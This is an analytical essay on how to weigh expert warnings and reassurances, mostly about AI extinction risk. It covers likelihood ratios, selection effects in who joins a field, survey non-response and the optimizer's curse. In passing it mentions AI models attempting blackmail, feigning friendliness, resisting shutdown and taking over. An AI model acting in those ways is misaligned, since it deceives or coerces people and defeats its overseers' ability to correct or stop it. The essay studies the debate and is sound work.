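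P(danger) = P(danger given concern) × P(concern) + P(danger given reassurance) × P(reassurance)

For the alarm-prone group, the listener's average estimate after hearing an opinion equals the starting estimate of 10%. The listener expects concern with probability 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.80, or 81.5%, which would raise the estimate to 11.66%, and reassurance with probability 18.5%, which would lower it to 2.70%. The average is 0.815 × 11.66% + 0.185 × 2.70%, or 10%, because a likely small increase balances an unlikely large decrease. The reverse holds for the reassurance-prone group, where a warning has a 5.7% chance of occurring and would raise the estimate to 53%.

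A listener who ignores this group's warnings but accepts its reassurances ends up with an average estimate of 0.815 × 10% + 0.185 × 2.70%, or about 8.7%. Before hearing anything, this listener can predict that consulting the group will make them less worried on average. If that prediction were sound, they should already have lowered their estimate. The drop comes from accepting only the reassurances, because it would occur on average even if the group's reports were unrelated to the danger.

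The error grows as reports accumulate. Suppose the technology is in fact dangerous and ten alarm-prone groups study it independently. If all ten voice concern, a consistent listener's estimate of the probability of danger rises from 10% to 38%, because ten weak warnings add up, while the one-sided listener's stays at 10%. The chance that at least one of the ten mistakenly reassures people is 40%. If exactly one does, the consistent listener's estimate ends at about 12% and the one-sided listener's at 3%. Real groups share sources and colleagues, so their warnings would add up to less, but the one-sided listener's estimate would still drift downward.

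People find this mistake hard to notice because they usually see only one outcome. Yudkowsky's example comes from Friedrich Spee von Langenfeld, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and published a book against the trials in 1631. The court took a wicked life as proof of guilt, but it also took a good life as proof, on the grounds that witches try to seem virtuous. It treated both fear and calm in prison the same way. Someone who attended a single trial would have heard only one side of each inference and might have found it reasonable. Spee had met many of the accused and knew that the court would have drawn the same conclusion from the opposite facts.

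In *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, Yudkowsky takes a more recent case from the psychologist Robyn Dawes. In February 1942 Earl Warren, then California's attorney general, argued for treating Japanese Americans as a threat. When a questioner pointed out that they had committed no sabotage, Warren called this "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". He could be right only if the absence of sabotage was more probable when Japanese Americans were organising it than when they weren't. But if nobody was organising sabotage, its absence was almost certain, and a plot could hardly have made it more probable. The absence might have been only weak evidence of innocence, if saboteurs were likely to wait, but it couldn't have been strong evidence of guilt.

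The rule leaves open whether a given report from specialists should make someone more or less afraid. A person might reasonably treat specialists' reassurance as bad news, on the grounds that relaxed specialists skip precautions and cause accidents. That person then has to treat specialists' worry as good news, at least on balance. The mistake, as in a witch trial, would be to become more afraid either way, taking worry as a sign that specialists know something terrible and calm as a sign that they are dangerously complacent.

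The rule is also about belief, not action. *Nature and the Machines* (2023), by Huw Price and Matthew Connelly, borrows an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms give heart tests to many healthy people with mild chest pain, because sending home one person with a failing heart is much worse than doing an unnecessary test. A doctor who puts the chance of heart trouble at 2% can order the test without raising that estimate. In the same way, a government may act on a weak warning and stay cautious after a strong reassurance if the possible harm is very large. This is consistent as long as officials don't adjust their probabilities to match the action they want.

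### Relying on direct evidence instead

A sceptic can accept all this and answer that they never relied on testimony. They ignore anxious and calm experts alike and look at what the technology does. This position is consistent, and it works well for many technologies. Early cars crashed often, and each crash harmed only a few people, so makers could see what went wrong while everyone else carried on.

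*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) takes roughly this position on AI. It replies to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI much more capable than humans would kill everyone. Barnett and his co-authors object that the book relies on parables and analogies. They want a theory that makes testable predictions about the systems that come before a hostile superintelligence, though they say it would be unreasonable to ask for evidence of one that already exists. They also point out that developers made cars, planes and electricity safer by releasing successive versions and fixing the problems, and argue that AI developers have been doing the same.

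Waiting for direct evidence of a risk works if small failures come before large ones and resemble them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this won't happen with AI, because developers can only test their methods on systems too weak to take over, and the methods then have to work the first time on a system strong enough to succeed. Barnett and colleagues reply that there is a wide range between the two, and compare the systems in the middle to Microsoft, which nobody can easily switch off but which can't take over the world. Tests can show how today's systems fail, but whether later ones will fail in the same way is partly a matter of theory until someone builds them. A sceptic who waits for direct evidence on that question may get it only after the harm has happened.

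A fairly long record can still be too short to reveal a serious risk. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart after launch in January 1986 because rubber seals in a booster rocket failed in the cold. All seven crew members died. As Price and Connelly recount, engineers at the company that made the boosters had foreseen the problem six months earlier and argued for hours against the launch, but their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. NASA's management put the risk of catastrophic failure at 1 in 100,000, while engineers put it at about 1 in 100.

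The shuttle had flown 24 times before the Challenger accident, and every crew had returned safely. If the true risk was 1 in 100 per flight, there was a 79% chance of such a record. If it was 1 in 100,000, as management claimed, the record was almost certain. The 24 safe flights therefore favoured management's figure by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3, even though one figure was a thousand times the other. The engineers had better evidence about the seals, but NASA officials could learn of it only by listening to them.

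Anyone who ignores testimony faces this difficulty. A legislator doesn't inspect rocket seals or run tests on AI systems, so most of what they call direct evidence is a specialist's account of a measurement. They could trust experts' measurements and ignore their opinions, which is a sensible distinction because other laboratories can often repeat a measurement. But someone still has to decide which measurements to make and what they imply about a larger or newer system, and those judgments are expert opinion.

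Direct evidence also fails if the sceptic explains it away. A reader commenting on the essay by Barnett and colleagues complains that when researchers demonstrate dangerous behaviour in an AI system, people dismiss it because the researchers provoked it or used a toy environment. That dismissal can be reasonable. If a researcher can get nearly any system to misbehave by staging the scene, the misbehaviour has a likelihood ratio close to 1. But then good behaviour in the same test would be very surprising and should count strongly for safety. If the sceptic instead expects safe systems to pass the test, failing it has to count as evidence of danger, even in a staged scene.

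The same check applies to the pessimists. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives, because its developers trained it to seem friendly and it would probably do so whether or not its motives were good. They are right to give friendly behaviour little weight. But they also count hostile behaviour, such as a model's attempt at blackmail, as evidence, and if hostile behaviour counts, friendly behaviour must count for something too. They can give hostile behaviour more weight, because it is more surprising when developers have tried to prevent it, but they can't dismiss years of mostly friendly behaviour entirely.

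### Naming the report in advance

Yudkowsky says that scientists write down their predictions before an experiment because of Spee's problem. A person weighing expert opinion can do the same by writing down in advance which report would change their mind. The note should name the kind of source as well as the content of the report. Otherwise, a listener can accept in principle that a warning would matter and then decide that every actual warning comes from someone biased or ignorant.

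Take the new reactor near the hill farms again. A resident who puts the chance of serious contamination at 10% might write: "If most of the reactor safety engineers who have never worked for this company say by next June that the design is unsafe, I will raise my estimate to 40%." Suppose the resident thinks that there is a 15% chance of such a report. Conservation of expected evidence then fixes what must happen if June passes without one:

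0.15 × 40% + 0.85 × *x* = 10%, so *x* = 4.7%

The resident has to agree to cut the estimate by about half if the engineers don't issue the warning. If that drop seems too large, then 40% was too large a rise. A resident who can't think of any source whose warning would raise the estimate should stop mentioning the engineers who think the design is safe.

A resident's note about which expert report would make them worry is worth little if experts would almost never make that report. Suppose the resident promises to worry when every engineer in the world agrees that the reactor's design is unsafe. There might be a 1% chance of such agreement if the reactor is dangerous and almost none if it is safe. Agreement would be overwhelming evidence of danger, but a lack of agreement would be about 0.99 times as likely if the reactor is dangerous as if it is safe. The resident will therefore almost certainly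 never have to keep the promise, and will learn almost nothing from the lack of agreement. A useful note names a report that experts would probably make if the danger were real, and early enough for people to act on it.

Writers on AI have proposed similar tests called *canaries*, after the birds that miners carried underground because bad air affected the birds first. dw2blog's *Agreement on AGI canary signals* (2023) describes choosing a canary as a way to make a view of the future falsifiable. A person names something they don't expect to happen and says they will rethink their opinion if it does. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes finding such signs by asking experts which advances in AI would lead to others. The advantage is that people with opposite expectations can agree on a sign before they know whose view it will count against.

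The AI researcher Oren Etzioni, who doubts that AI threatens humanity, published a list of "canaries", or early warning signs, in 2020. According to the forum summary *New article from Oren Etzioni*, the list included fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, AI that can formulate its own learning problems, and success at limited versions of the Turing test, in which a computer tries to pass for a human in conversation. Etzioni left out the full Turing test because a pass would come too late to serve as a warning. Few people on either side of the argument have publicly committed themselves to such a list.

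The list also has avoidable weaknesses. People could argue about whether a driverless taxi that works only in certain cities counts as "fully self-driving." More importantly, the items on the list are signs that powerful AI is getting close, but Etzioni and his critics also disagree about how dangerous it would be and whether people would have enough time to make it safe. Someone could see every sign appear and conclude only that AI had become very useful. A commitment about danger would have to be tied to more direct evidence of it, such as a finding by independent testers that developers can't reliably stop their systems from resisting shutdown.

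People sometimes have good reasons to withdraw a commitment. The resident might discover, for example, that a rival company had paid the engineers. To check whether this is an excuse, the resident can ask whether they would also have distrusted a reassuring report after the discovery, or at least changed its weight in the way the payment implies. A report can also be evidence of its source's reliability, which complicates the calculation, but the resident has to apply that reasoning to both possible reports.

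### How people dismissed warnings about AI, 2014 to 2023

Between 2014 and 2016, the most famous people warning about AI were from outside the field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on how AI smarter than humans could go wrong, and the physicist Stephen Hawking and the businessmen Elon Musk and Bill Gates expressed similar fears. Fortune's *Forget the naysayers, robots pose no threat to humanity, these experts say* (2015) and Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) both contrasted the famous worriers with calmer experts. The Popular Science article interviewed people chosen for their experience in machine learning, including Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal. It introduced them with the line "If anyone knows whether it's time to panic, it's these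 researchers."

In a 2016 article in *MIT Technology Review*, Etzioni used a survey to argue that few of "the people who should really know" thought AI was a threat to humanity. He had asked fellows of the main American association for AI research when they thought superintelligence would arrive. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records 80 responses, a response rate of 41%. None of the respondents expected superintelligence within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it to take more than 25 years, and 25% said it would never happen.

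The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked only about timing, not about a threat to humanity, and had then treated "more than 25 years" as beyond the foreseeable horizon. Russell, who had been warning about AI, was among those who had chosen that answer. Bostrom had cited a survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers that did ask about outcomes. More than half of those who responded gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity.

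Dafoe and Russell make the stronger argument. A fellow who expected superintelligence to arrive in 2060 would have given Etzioni the same answer whether they thought it would be disastrous or harmless. Most of the answers therefore had a likelihood ratio close to 1 on whether superintelligence would be dangerous, however well qualified the fellows were. The 25% who said "never" are an exception, because superintelligence can't harm anyone if it never arrives. In his response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, but said he still disagreed on many of the details.

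The claim that only outsiders were worried was already false in 2015, when Slate Star Codex's blog post *AI Researchers On AI Risk* listed well-known professors and industry scientists in the field who had spoken or written about extreme risks. Dafoe and Russell mention Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and Marvin Minsky, who raised the problem decades earlier. People continued to make this claim anyway. In 2017 the roboticist Rodney Brooks said of Hawking and other worried figures that "they don't work in AI", in an interview reproduced in *Rodney Brooks talking good sense about robots again* (2017). A year later ITIF (2018), an American technology think tank, dismissed Musk's warnings on the grounds that his expertise was in engineering, not computer science.

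In the *New Scientist* article *Facing AI extinction* (April 2023), an AI researcher described the same habit. The researcher wrote that people in the field had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded, because earlier waves of excitement about AI had come to nothing. According to the article, they were also too quick to call outsiders who raised the question ignorant, though they often didn't know the arguments themselves. If so, some of the field's calm in 2015 was a poor guide to the danger, since researchers who hadn't considered the question would have been calm whatever the answer was.

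On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by hundreds of people, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the three researchers who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for the methods behind modern AI. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also signed. Critics could no longer dismiss the signers as people who didn't work in AI, and they began to question their motives. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning* quotes Dylan Baker, an engineer at an institute that studies AI's present harms, who called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm".

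Popular Science had published both dismissals, but they were by different writers eight years apart, and the second article mostly reported what critics said. Baker may never have thought that outsiders' warnings were worthless. A person who makes only one of the two dismissals can be consistent. Someone who distrusts company executives can still listen to academics, and someone who distrusts amateurs can still listen to executives. Only a person who makes both dismissals, and uses them to give every warning a weight of zero, has the symmetry problem. A public debate can move from one dismissal to the other without any participant contradicting themselves, but a reader who accepts both will end up dismissing everyone's warnings.

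Readers who had accepted the 2015 argument should have changed their minds in 2023. They had agreed that experienced machine-learning researchers would know when to worry, and the article had named some. Of the two best known, Bengio had since signed the statement and LeCun still disagreed with it. This split was well short of a consensus on danger, but anyone who had been relying on both men to be calm should have raised their estimate of the risk.

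LeCun came close to making both dismissals within one year. In early May 2023, the forum post *Most leading AI experts believe that advanced AI could be extremely dangerous to humanity* quoted him as saying that people who are terrified of human-level AI "are rarely the people who actually build AI models". That autumn, in a post that Futurism quotes, he accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would put them in control of the industry. These three companies were building some of the world's most advanced models.

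The two statements don't quite contradict each other. LeCun said "rarely", not "never", and he accused only three executives of lobbying, not everyone who had signed. He also has technical arguments that AI will be controllable, which don't depend on anyone's motives. But neither statement is a reason to ignore Hinton, who built such models and had left Google to speak freely, or Bengio, who is a professor. LeCun was also working for a large AI company, Meta, so anyone who discounts the three executives' warnings because of their interests has to consider his when he offers reassurance. The argument over motives has continued as more warnings have come from inside the companies. In September 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic insiders said AI could end humanity this decade.

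Writers who worry about AI can make the same mistake. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) sorts people who doubt the danger into types. Some are "non-experts", whose views he says should carry little weight because they have no training in AI safety. Others are "wrong experts", who know how to build AI but have not studied its dangers. He adds that many researchers and executives have a conflict of interest because their careers depend on AI development continuing. These are the same charges of ignorance and bias, made this time against people who doubt the danger, and together they apply to nearly everyone who might say that AI is safe.

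Yampolskiy is more even-handed than this makes him sound, since he says that too many unqualified people join the discussion on either side. However, his categories leave AI safety researchers as almost the only people qualified to judge the risk, and people often enter that field because they are already worried. They resemble the alarm-prone group in the table, so their warnings deserve less weight than their knowledge would suggest. A reader who accepts Yampolskiy's categories should be most impressed by safety researchers who study the problem for years and decide that the danger is small, and should be willing to say beforehand how many such researchers it would take to persuade them.

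The website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book raises a subtler case. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!* says that disagreement among AI scientists is a sign of an immature field and should worry people, because companies are building powerful systems without understanding them. The inference is reasonable but incomplete, since Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably be even more worried if every AI scientist agreed that the danger was severe. If both disagreement and agreement on danger raise the estimate of risk, agreement on safety must lower it by enough to balance the other two. A reader who would dismiss agreement on safety as complacency or self-interest can't count the present disagreement as a reason for alarm.

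## Correcting for who joins a field and who answers surveys

The people who know most about a danger usually chose to study it, and those who already thought it was real had more reason to do so. This can create a *selection effect*, a distortion that arises when something linked to people's opinions affects who gets heard. *The Paradox of Expert Opinion*, an essay on an internet forum, argues that selection effects are often strongest for the best-informed opinions. Its example is philosophers of religion, 70% of whom accept theism or lean towards it, compared with 16% of all the philosophers in the same survey. Many of them probably believed in God before they took up the subject.

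According to the essay, this would happen even if every expert were perfectly rational. Suppose all scientists start with the same priors and values. By chance they come across different evidence about some danger, so some think it more likely than others. Each then picks the field where learning more would do the most good. Research on a danger is worth more if the danger is probably real, so the scientists whose evidence pointed that way join the field, and the rest study something else. The people in the field therefore end up more worried about the danger than the whole group of scientists who could have joined it.

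A commenter objected that rational people with the same priors can't keep disagreeing once they know each other's opinions. The essay's author replied that this would require them to share every belief faster than new evidence arrived. Scientists don't come close to doing that, so the mechanism probably works much as the essay describes.

### Working backwards from the field

Suppose that 1,000 people are capable of studying a new technology, and that 200 of them are worried about it. Some go on to study its dangers and others take jobs building it. With made-up joining rates, the result might be:

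| | Worried | Unworried | Share worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone capable | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Those who study the danger | 120 (60% join) | 80 (10% join) | 60% |
| Those who build the technology | 10 (5% join) | 160 (20% join) | 6% |

Someone who polls the people studying the danger will find that most are worried, although only a fifth of capable people are. To reverse the calculation, the pollster divides the odds of worry in the field by how much more likely worried people were to join:

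odds among everyone capable = odds in the field ÷ (joining rate of the worried ÷ joining rate of the unworried)

The odds in the field are 120 to 80, or 1.5, and the worried were six times as likely to join. Dividing 1.5 by 6 gives odds of 0.25, which means 20% of capable people were worried. The pollster needs the ratio of the joining rates, but not the number of people who could have joined. The answer depends heavily on that ratio. If it were 3, the same field would imply that 33% of capable people were worried, and if it were 12, only 11%. For the philosophers of religion, selection alone would explain the gap if theists were about 12 times as likely as other philosophers to enter the field. Pollsters could measure such a ratio by asking students for their opinions before they specialise, and then seeing which of them join.

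Going back to 20% also ignores what the specialists have learned since joining. Suppose that after some years 30 of the 120 worried members have stopped worrying, and 8 of the 80 unworried ones have started. The field is then 49% worried. If study would have had the same effect on the people who never joined, 75% of the 200 worried people and 10% of the 800 unworried ones would end up worried, which is 230 people, or 23%. A listener should want this figure because it includes what specialists learned but excludes the effect of who chose to join. Calculating it requires a record of who changed their mind, including people who stopped worrying and left.

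Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, went into AI hoping to bring about superhuman AI sooner and only later decided that it was dangerous, so fear of AI can't explain his choice of field. But a single case like this is weak evidence, because people who change their minds dramatically are more likely to become well known.

The table's last row shows selection working the other way. People who expect a technology to be harmful are less likely to want to build it, so its builders tend to be confident that it is safe. The two professions in the table disagree sharply before anyone in either has learned anything. A listener who lowers safety researchers' estimates to allow for selection should therefore also raise the builders' estimates.

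Builders also tend to expect the technology to work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential. Such optimism can raise estimates of danger, since a technology that never works can't do much harm. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical about it producing explosive growth than staff at the leading companies were. The staff may have seen unpublished results, or may have joined because they already expected rapid progress.

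Correcting each part of a risk question separately is therefore safer. Because of selection, builders as a group probably expect powerful AI too early and worry too little about how it could fail. People who study the danger probably also expect it too early, but worry too much about how it could fail.

### How likely the warning was anyway

The computer scientist Wei Dai advises people who can't evaluate the arguments about AI themselves to estimate how much more likely the warning they heard would be if the risk were high than if it were low (the likelihood ratio). Dai thinks someone would probably try to make a living by warning about AI even if it were safe, so one apparent expert doing so is little evidence of danger.

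The strength of a warning also depends on how the listener heard it. Suppose that 80% of the members of a safety field would be worried if the technology were dangerous, and 50% if it were safe. A warning from a member picked at random has a likelihood ratio of 80/50, or 1.6, and raises a 10% estimate of danger to 15%. But a journalist who looks for a worried member will find one in either case, so that warning has a ratio of 1 and leaves the estimate at 10%. The same is true of a reassurance from a calm member if a journalist went looking for one.

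In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years researching pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, there and at OpenAI. Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reports that others at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind then gave warnings too, and lists nine experts. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a longtime AI safety researcher, as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

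Coxon's warning is more surprising than Christiano's, because Coxon helped build the models. But the leading AI companies employ thousands of people, and nine public warnings from experts would be likely even if AI were safe. Coxon's claim about what colleagues believe would be much stronger evidence if it were true of most of them. However, Coxon may have talked mainly to colleagues who shared the worry, and some people join Anthropic because they are already concerned about safety.

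### Who answers a survey

A survey of a whole field avoids the journalist's problem, but people still choose whether to take part. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an extreme case. Before an event at Harvard, the audience's median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was between 40% and 60%. AI researchers asked nearly the same question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. The paper attributes the gap partly to who chose to attend, though the wording differed slightly and AI had advanced a great deal between the two surveys.

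In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, about 42% of the specialists had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and many of its members worry about AI. An analyst can correct for this difference by reweighting the specialists' answers to match the superforecasters' attendance rate. Suppose, for illustration, that specialists who had attended gave an average risk of 10% and the others gave 3%. The specialists' overall average would be 5.9%, and reweighting would lower it to 3.6%. This correction is too large if some specialists went to meetups because they had studied the risk and found it serious.

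The 5% median from AI researchers comes from AI Impacts, a research project that has run four large surveys since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey, which questioned people who had published in leading AI venues. AI Impacts reached 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. In the published version, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

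Because 85% of the researchers didn't reply, we can learn very little about the whole group from the replies alone. Of those who replied, 38% gave a chance of 10% or more. If none of the others would have, the true share is 0.15 × 38%, or about 6%. If all of them would have, it is 6% + 85%, or 91%. The width of this worst-case range always equals the share who didn't reply, so narrowing it to 20 percentage points would require replies from 80% of the researchers.

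People who start a survey but don't finish it are a much smaller problem. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods says that 95% of those who answered anything in 2023 finished the survey. Even if those who quit were the least concerned, the median estimate of extinction risk would still be 5%.

Narrowing the range for the 85% who did not reply requires an assumption about how strongly worry affects the decision to reply. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), a critic pointed out that some medical journals require response rates above 60%, and suspected that unconcerned researchers had ignored the invitation. Christiano replied with a calculation like the one for joining a field. Suppose that 40% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more. If worried researchers were three times as likely to reply, the true share would be about 20%. Christiano thought an effect that large was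 implausible, because the biggest differences in response rates between groups, such as academia and industry, were about 1.5 to 1. A ratio of 1.5 in either direction would put the true share between roughly 30% and 50%.

Christiano was already worried about AI, but there is other evidence that the bias was modest. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and the questions didn't mention extinction until the third page. The median risk was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, and who had no obvious reason to take part out of fear. Some of the bias may have lowered the estimate of the risk, since researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely than average to reply and gave higher estimates.

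The same check reveals a different weakness, because if people who have barely thought about the question give the same answer as everyone else, the 5% median may be closer to a first impression than to an expert finding. Christiano thought this was a much bigger complication than non-response. The survey is good evidence against the old claim that AI researchers see no danger, but weaker evidence about how large the danger is.

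For *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Scientific American interviewed researchers who distrusted the 2023 results. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to answer after reading the questions because he thought many of them were written from the perspective of people who expect disaster. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics specialist, ignored the invitation because she doesn't usually answer strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspected that the survey attracted junior researchers and people keen to be heard, and noted that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Refusals like Dietterich's bias the result because they are connected to the researcher's opinion of the risks. Mitchell's reason was mostly unrelated to risk, so even many refusals like hers would bias the result less.

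AI Impacts ran its next survey in 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which summarises the respondents' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". AI Impacts had contacted tens of thousands of people, so the response rate was probably below 8%, about half the rate in 2023. If so, the worst-case range for any share of researchers would be more than 90 percentage points wide. Low rates are common in this field (another large survey of AI researchers got 4%), but they make the results depend even more on the assumption that worry has little effect on who replies.

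### How the wording changes the answer

Even when a survey reaches the right people, their answers can depend on how the questions are worded. Dietterich objected that some of the 2023 questions told respondents to assume that people will eventually build machines able to outperform humans at every task. A researcher who gives such machines a 50% chance of ever existing, and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if they do, would answer 10% to a question with that assumption, but puts the overall risk from them at 5%. But the questions that asked directly about extinction or severe disempowerment did not state this assumption, and their medians were still 5% or 10%.

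Those medians are hard to reconcile. AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the question. The median was 10% for the version about humans losing control of AI and 5% for the version about AI advances causing extinction in any way. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the narrower question should have had the lower median. Mentioning a specific cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

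The wording had a larger effect on forecasts of timing. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and others when machines could do every occupation. The forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, although an occupation consists of tasks. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* found that other writers had reported the date for tasks far more widely, so selective reporting further filtered what their readers saw of the survey.

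The answer format also affects people's estimates. The organisers of the 2022 tournament gave one group examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked for the probability of extinction as "1 in X". Their estimates were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in percentages. Grace, who leads AI Impacts, replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that someone who thought the risk was one in a million would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. This reply seems right for the median, but it doesn't settle which format gives the better estimate.

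An assessor can reduce these problems by reporting the answers to every version of a question and comparing answers to the same version over time. In 2022 researchers expected machines to be able to do every task by 2060, but in 2023 they expected this by 2047. If the wording shifts both dates by a similar amount, the 13-year change is more reliable than either date.

### Why people worry most about the risks they can't study

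Selection also affects which dangers people discuss. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argues in *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* that even a rational person will usually end up most worried about the risks that are hardest to analyse. Suppose someone gives each of several proposed threats to human survival a 10% chance of being serious. Clear evidence about any one of them would then have a 90% chance of being reassuring. People can study climate change with tested models and past temperatures, so this person's worry about human extinction from it will probably fall. Researchers on hostile AI have to rely more on analogies and abstract arguments, so the person's estimate for that risk stays near 10%.

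Garfinkel compares this to two slot machines. Each has a 10% chance of being a type that always pays and a 90% chance of being a type that never does. The first has a model number, so a player can phone the manufacturer, and will probably learn that it never pays. The second has no markings, so the player should still give it a 10% chance. A player who gets bad news about the first machine is right to prefer the second. This doesn't violate conservation of expected evidence, because before the call, the small chance of good news about the first machine balanced the large chance of bad news.

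If Garfinkel is right, the fact that people rank AI above climate change as a threat to survival is weaker evidence about AI than it seems. That isn't a reason to lower the estimate for AI, because 10% is still the right figure until better evidence arrives. When evidence is scarce, people disagree mostly about the starting estimate, and commenters mostly questioned the 10%. One expected that 99% of the threats that sound plausible at first would fall to 1% after study and the rest would prove certain, which gives a starting estimate of only about 2%. Another thought that 50% might be reasonable for a technology more powerful than humans.

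titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, makes a more radical argument, based on what statisticians call the *optimizer's curse*. If someone estimates many quantities with some error and picks the highest estimate, they have probably picked one that was too high. The winner of an auction often overpays for the same reason. titotal, a pseudonymous blogger, simulated a researcher ranking threats to humanity:

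1. Draw the true probability of extinction for each of 100 threats. The minimum is 1 in 10 million, and threats at least ten times as dangerous are ten times as rare.
2. Multiply each probability by a random error, so that the researcher's estimate is within a factor of 100 of the truth about 68% of the time.
3. Pick the threat with the highest estimate and compare the estimate with the truth.
4. Repeat this thousands of times.

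The median estimate for the top threat was about 60,000 times too high. In one run, the researcher would have put the top threat at 6.64% when the true figure was 0.00002%. The overestimate fell to about 1,000 times with only ten threats, and to a little over 100 times in a version with smaller errors and more varied threats. titotal also mixed well-understood threats with speculative ones that had larger errors. The top speculative threat typically looked 175 times as dangerous as the top well-understood one, but was really about a quarter as dangerous.

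A commenter, dan.pandori, replied that the choice of figures explains the result, because the errors vary far more than the true risks do. Another, Jack_S, objected that the model almost rules out serious threats from the start and leaves out learning from evidence. The model's first step supports Jack_S's objection, since it gives each threat only a 1 in 100,000 chance of having a true probability above 1%. An estimate can't exceed 100%, so it can be 50,000 times too high only if the true risk is below 1 in 50,000. titotal's headline figure therefore applies only if the threat at the top of the list is tiny, so it can't settle whether AI is a serious threat.

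titotal acknowledges that nobody can check the model against real extinctions and that its assumed distribution of threats may be wrong. The two also disagree about history. titotal suggests that an early overestimate of AI risk spread through a closely connected community, while Jack_S says that many people identified the risk independently, often before anyone had ranked it. If Jack_S is right, their errors would partly cancel out when someone averages their estimates.

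The curse is real, and the usual remedy is to move an estimate towards the prior, further when the estimate is less reliable. Suppose a listener thinks a typical proposed threat has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction, and that about two-thirds of threats are within a factor of 10 of that. An expert puts one threat at 5%. If the expert's errors are also usually within a factor of 10, the corrected estimate is halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale, or about 0.2%. If the errors are usually within a factor of 100, it falls to about 0.03%. But if the listener thinks about two-thirds of threats are within a factor of 100 of the typical one, and the expert's errors are usually within a factor of 10, the corrected estimate is about 1.4%.

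The same correction raises estimates that are unusually low. If the threats and the expert's errors both vary by a factor of 10, an estimate of 1 in 10 million becomes about 1 in 320,000. Someone who lowers the highest risk estimate on a list because of the optimizer's curse should also expect the lowest one to be too low.

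## Correcting for financial and other interests

People who sell smoke alarms profit when customers worry about fires, but their profits don't affect how often houses burn. An interest can make someone more likely to make a claim without making the claim false. How much the interest weakens the claim as evidence depends on whether the claim serves that interest.

Suppose a company's chief scientist studies its new technology and has an 80% chance of concluding that it is dangerous if it is, and a 50% chance if it isn't. A scientist with nothing to gain reports that conclusion honestly, so a warning has a likelihood ratio of 80/50, or 1.6. Now suppose warnings are good for business, and the scientist also warns half the time after concluding that the technology is safe. The chance of a warning becomes 90% if the technology is dangerous and 75% if it is safe, and the ratio falls to 1.2. A warning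 would raise a listener's estimate of the probability of danger from 10% to 12%, rather than to 15%. A reassurance would lower it to about 4% with or without the motive, because the motive halves the chance of reassurance whether the technology is dangerous or safe.

The psychologists Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) distinguish a source's expertise, which is how closely its reports follow the truth, from its bias, which is how far its reports tend to err in one direction. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high is biased but still useful, because its owner can subtract two. A listener rarely knows how much to correct for a person's bias, but can often work out its direction.

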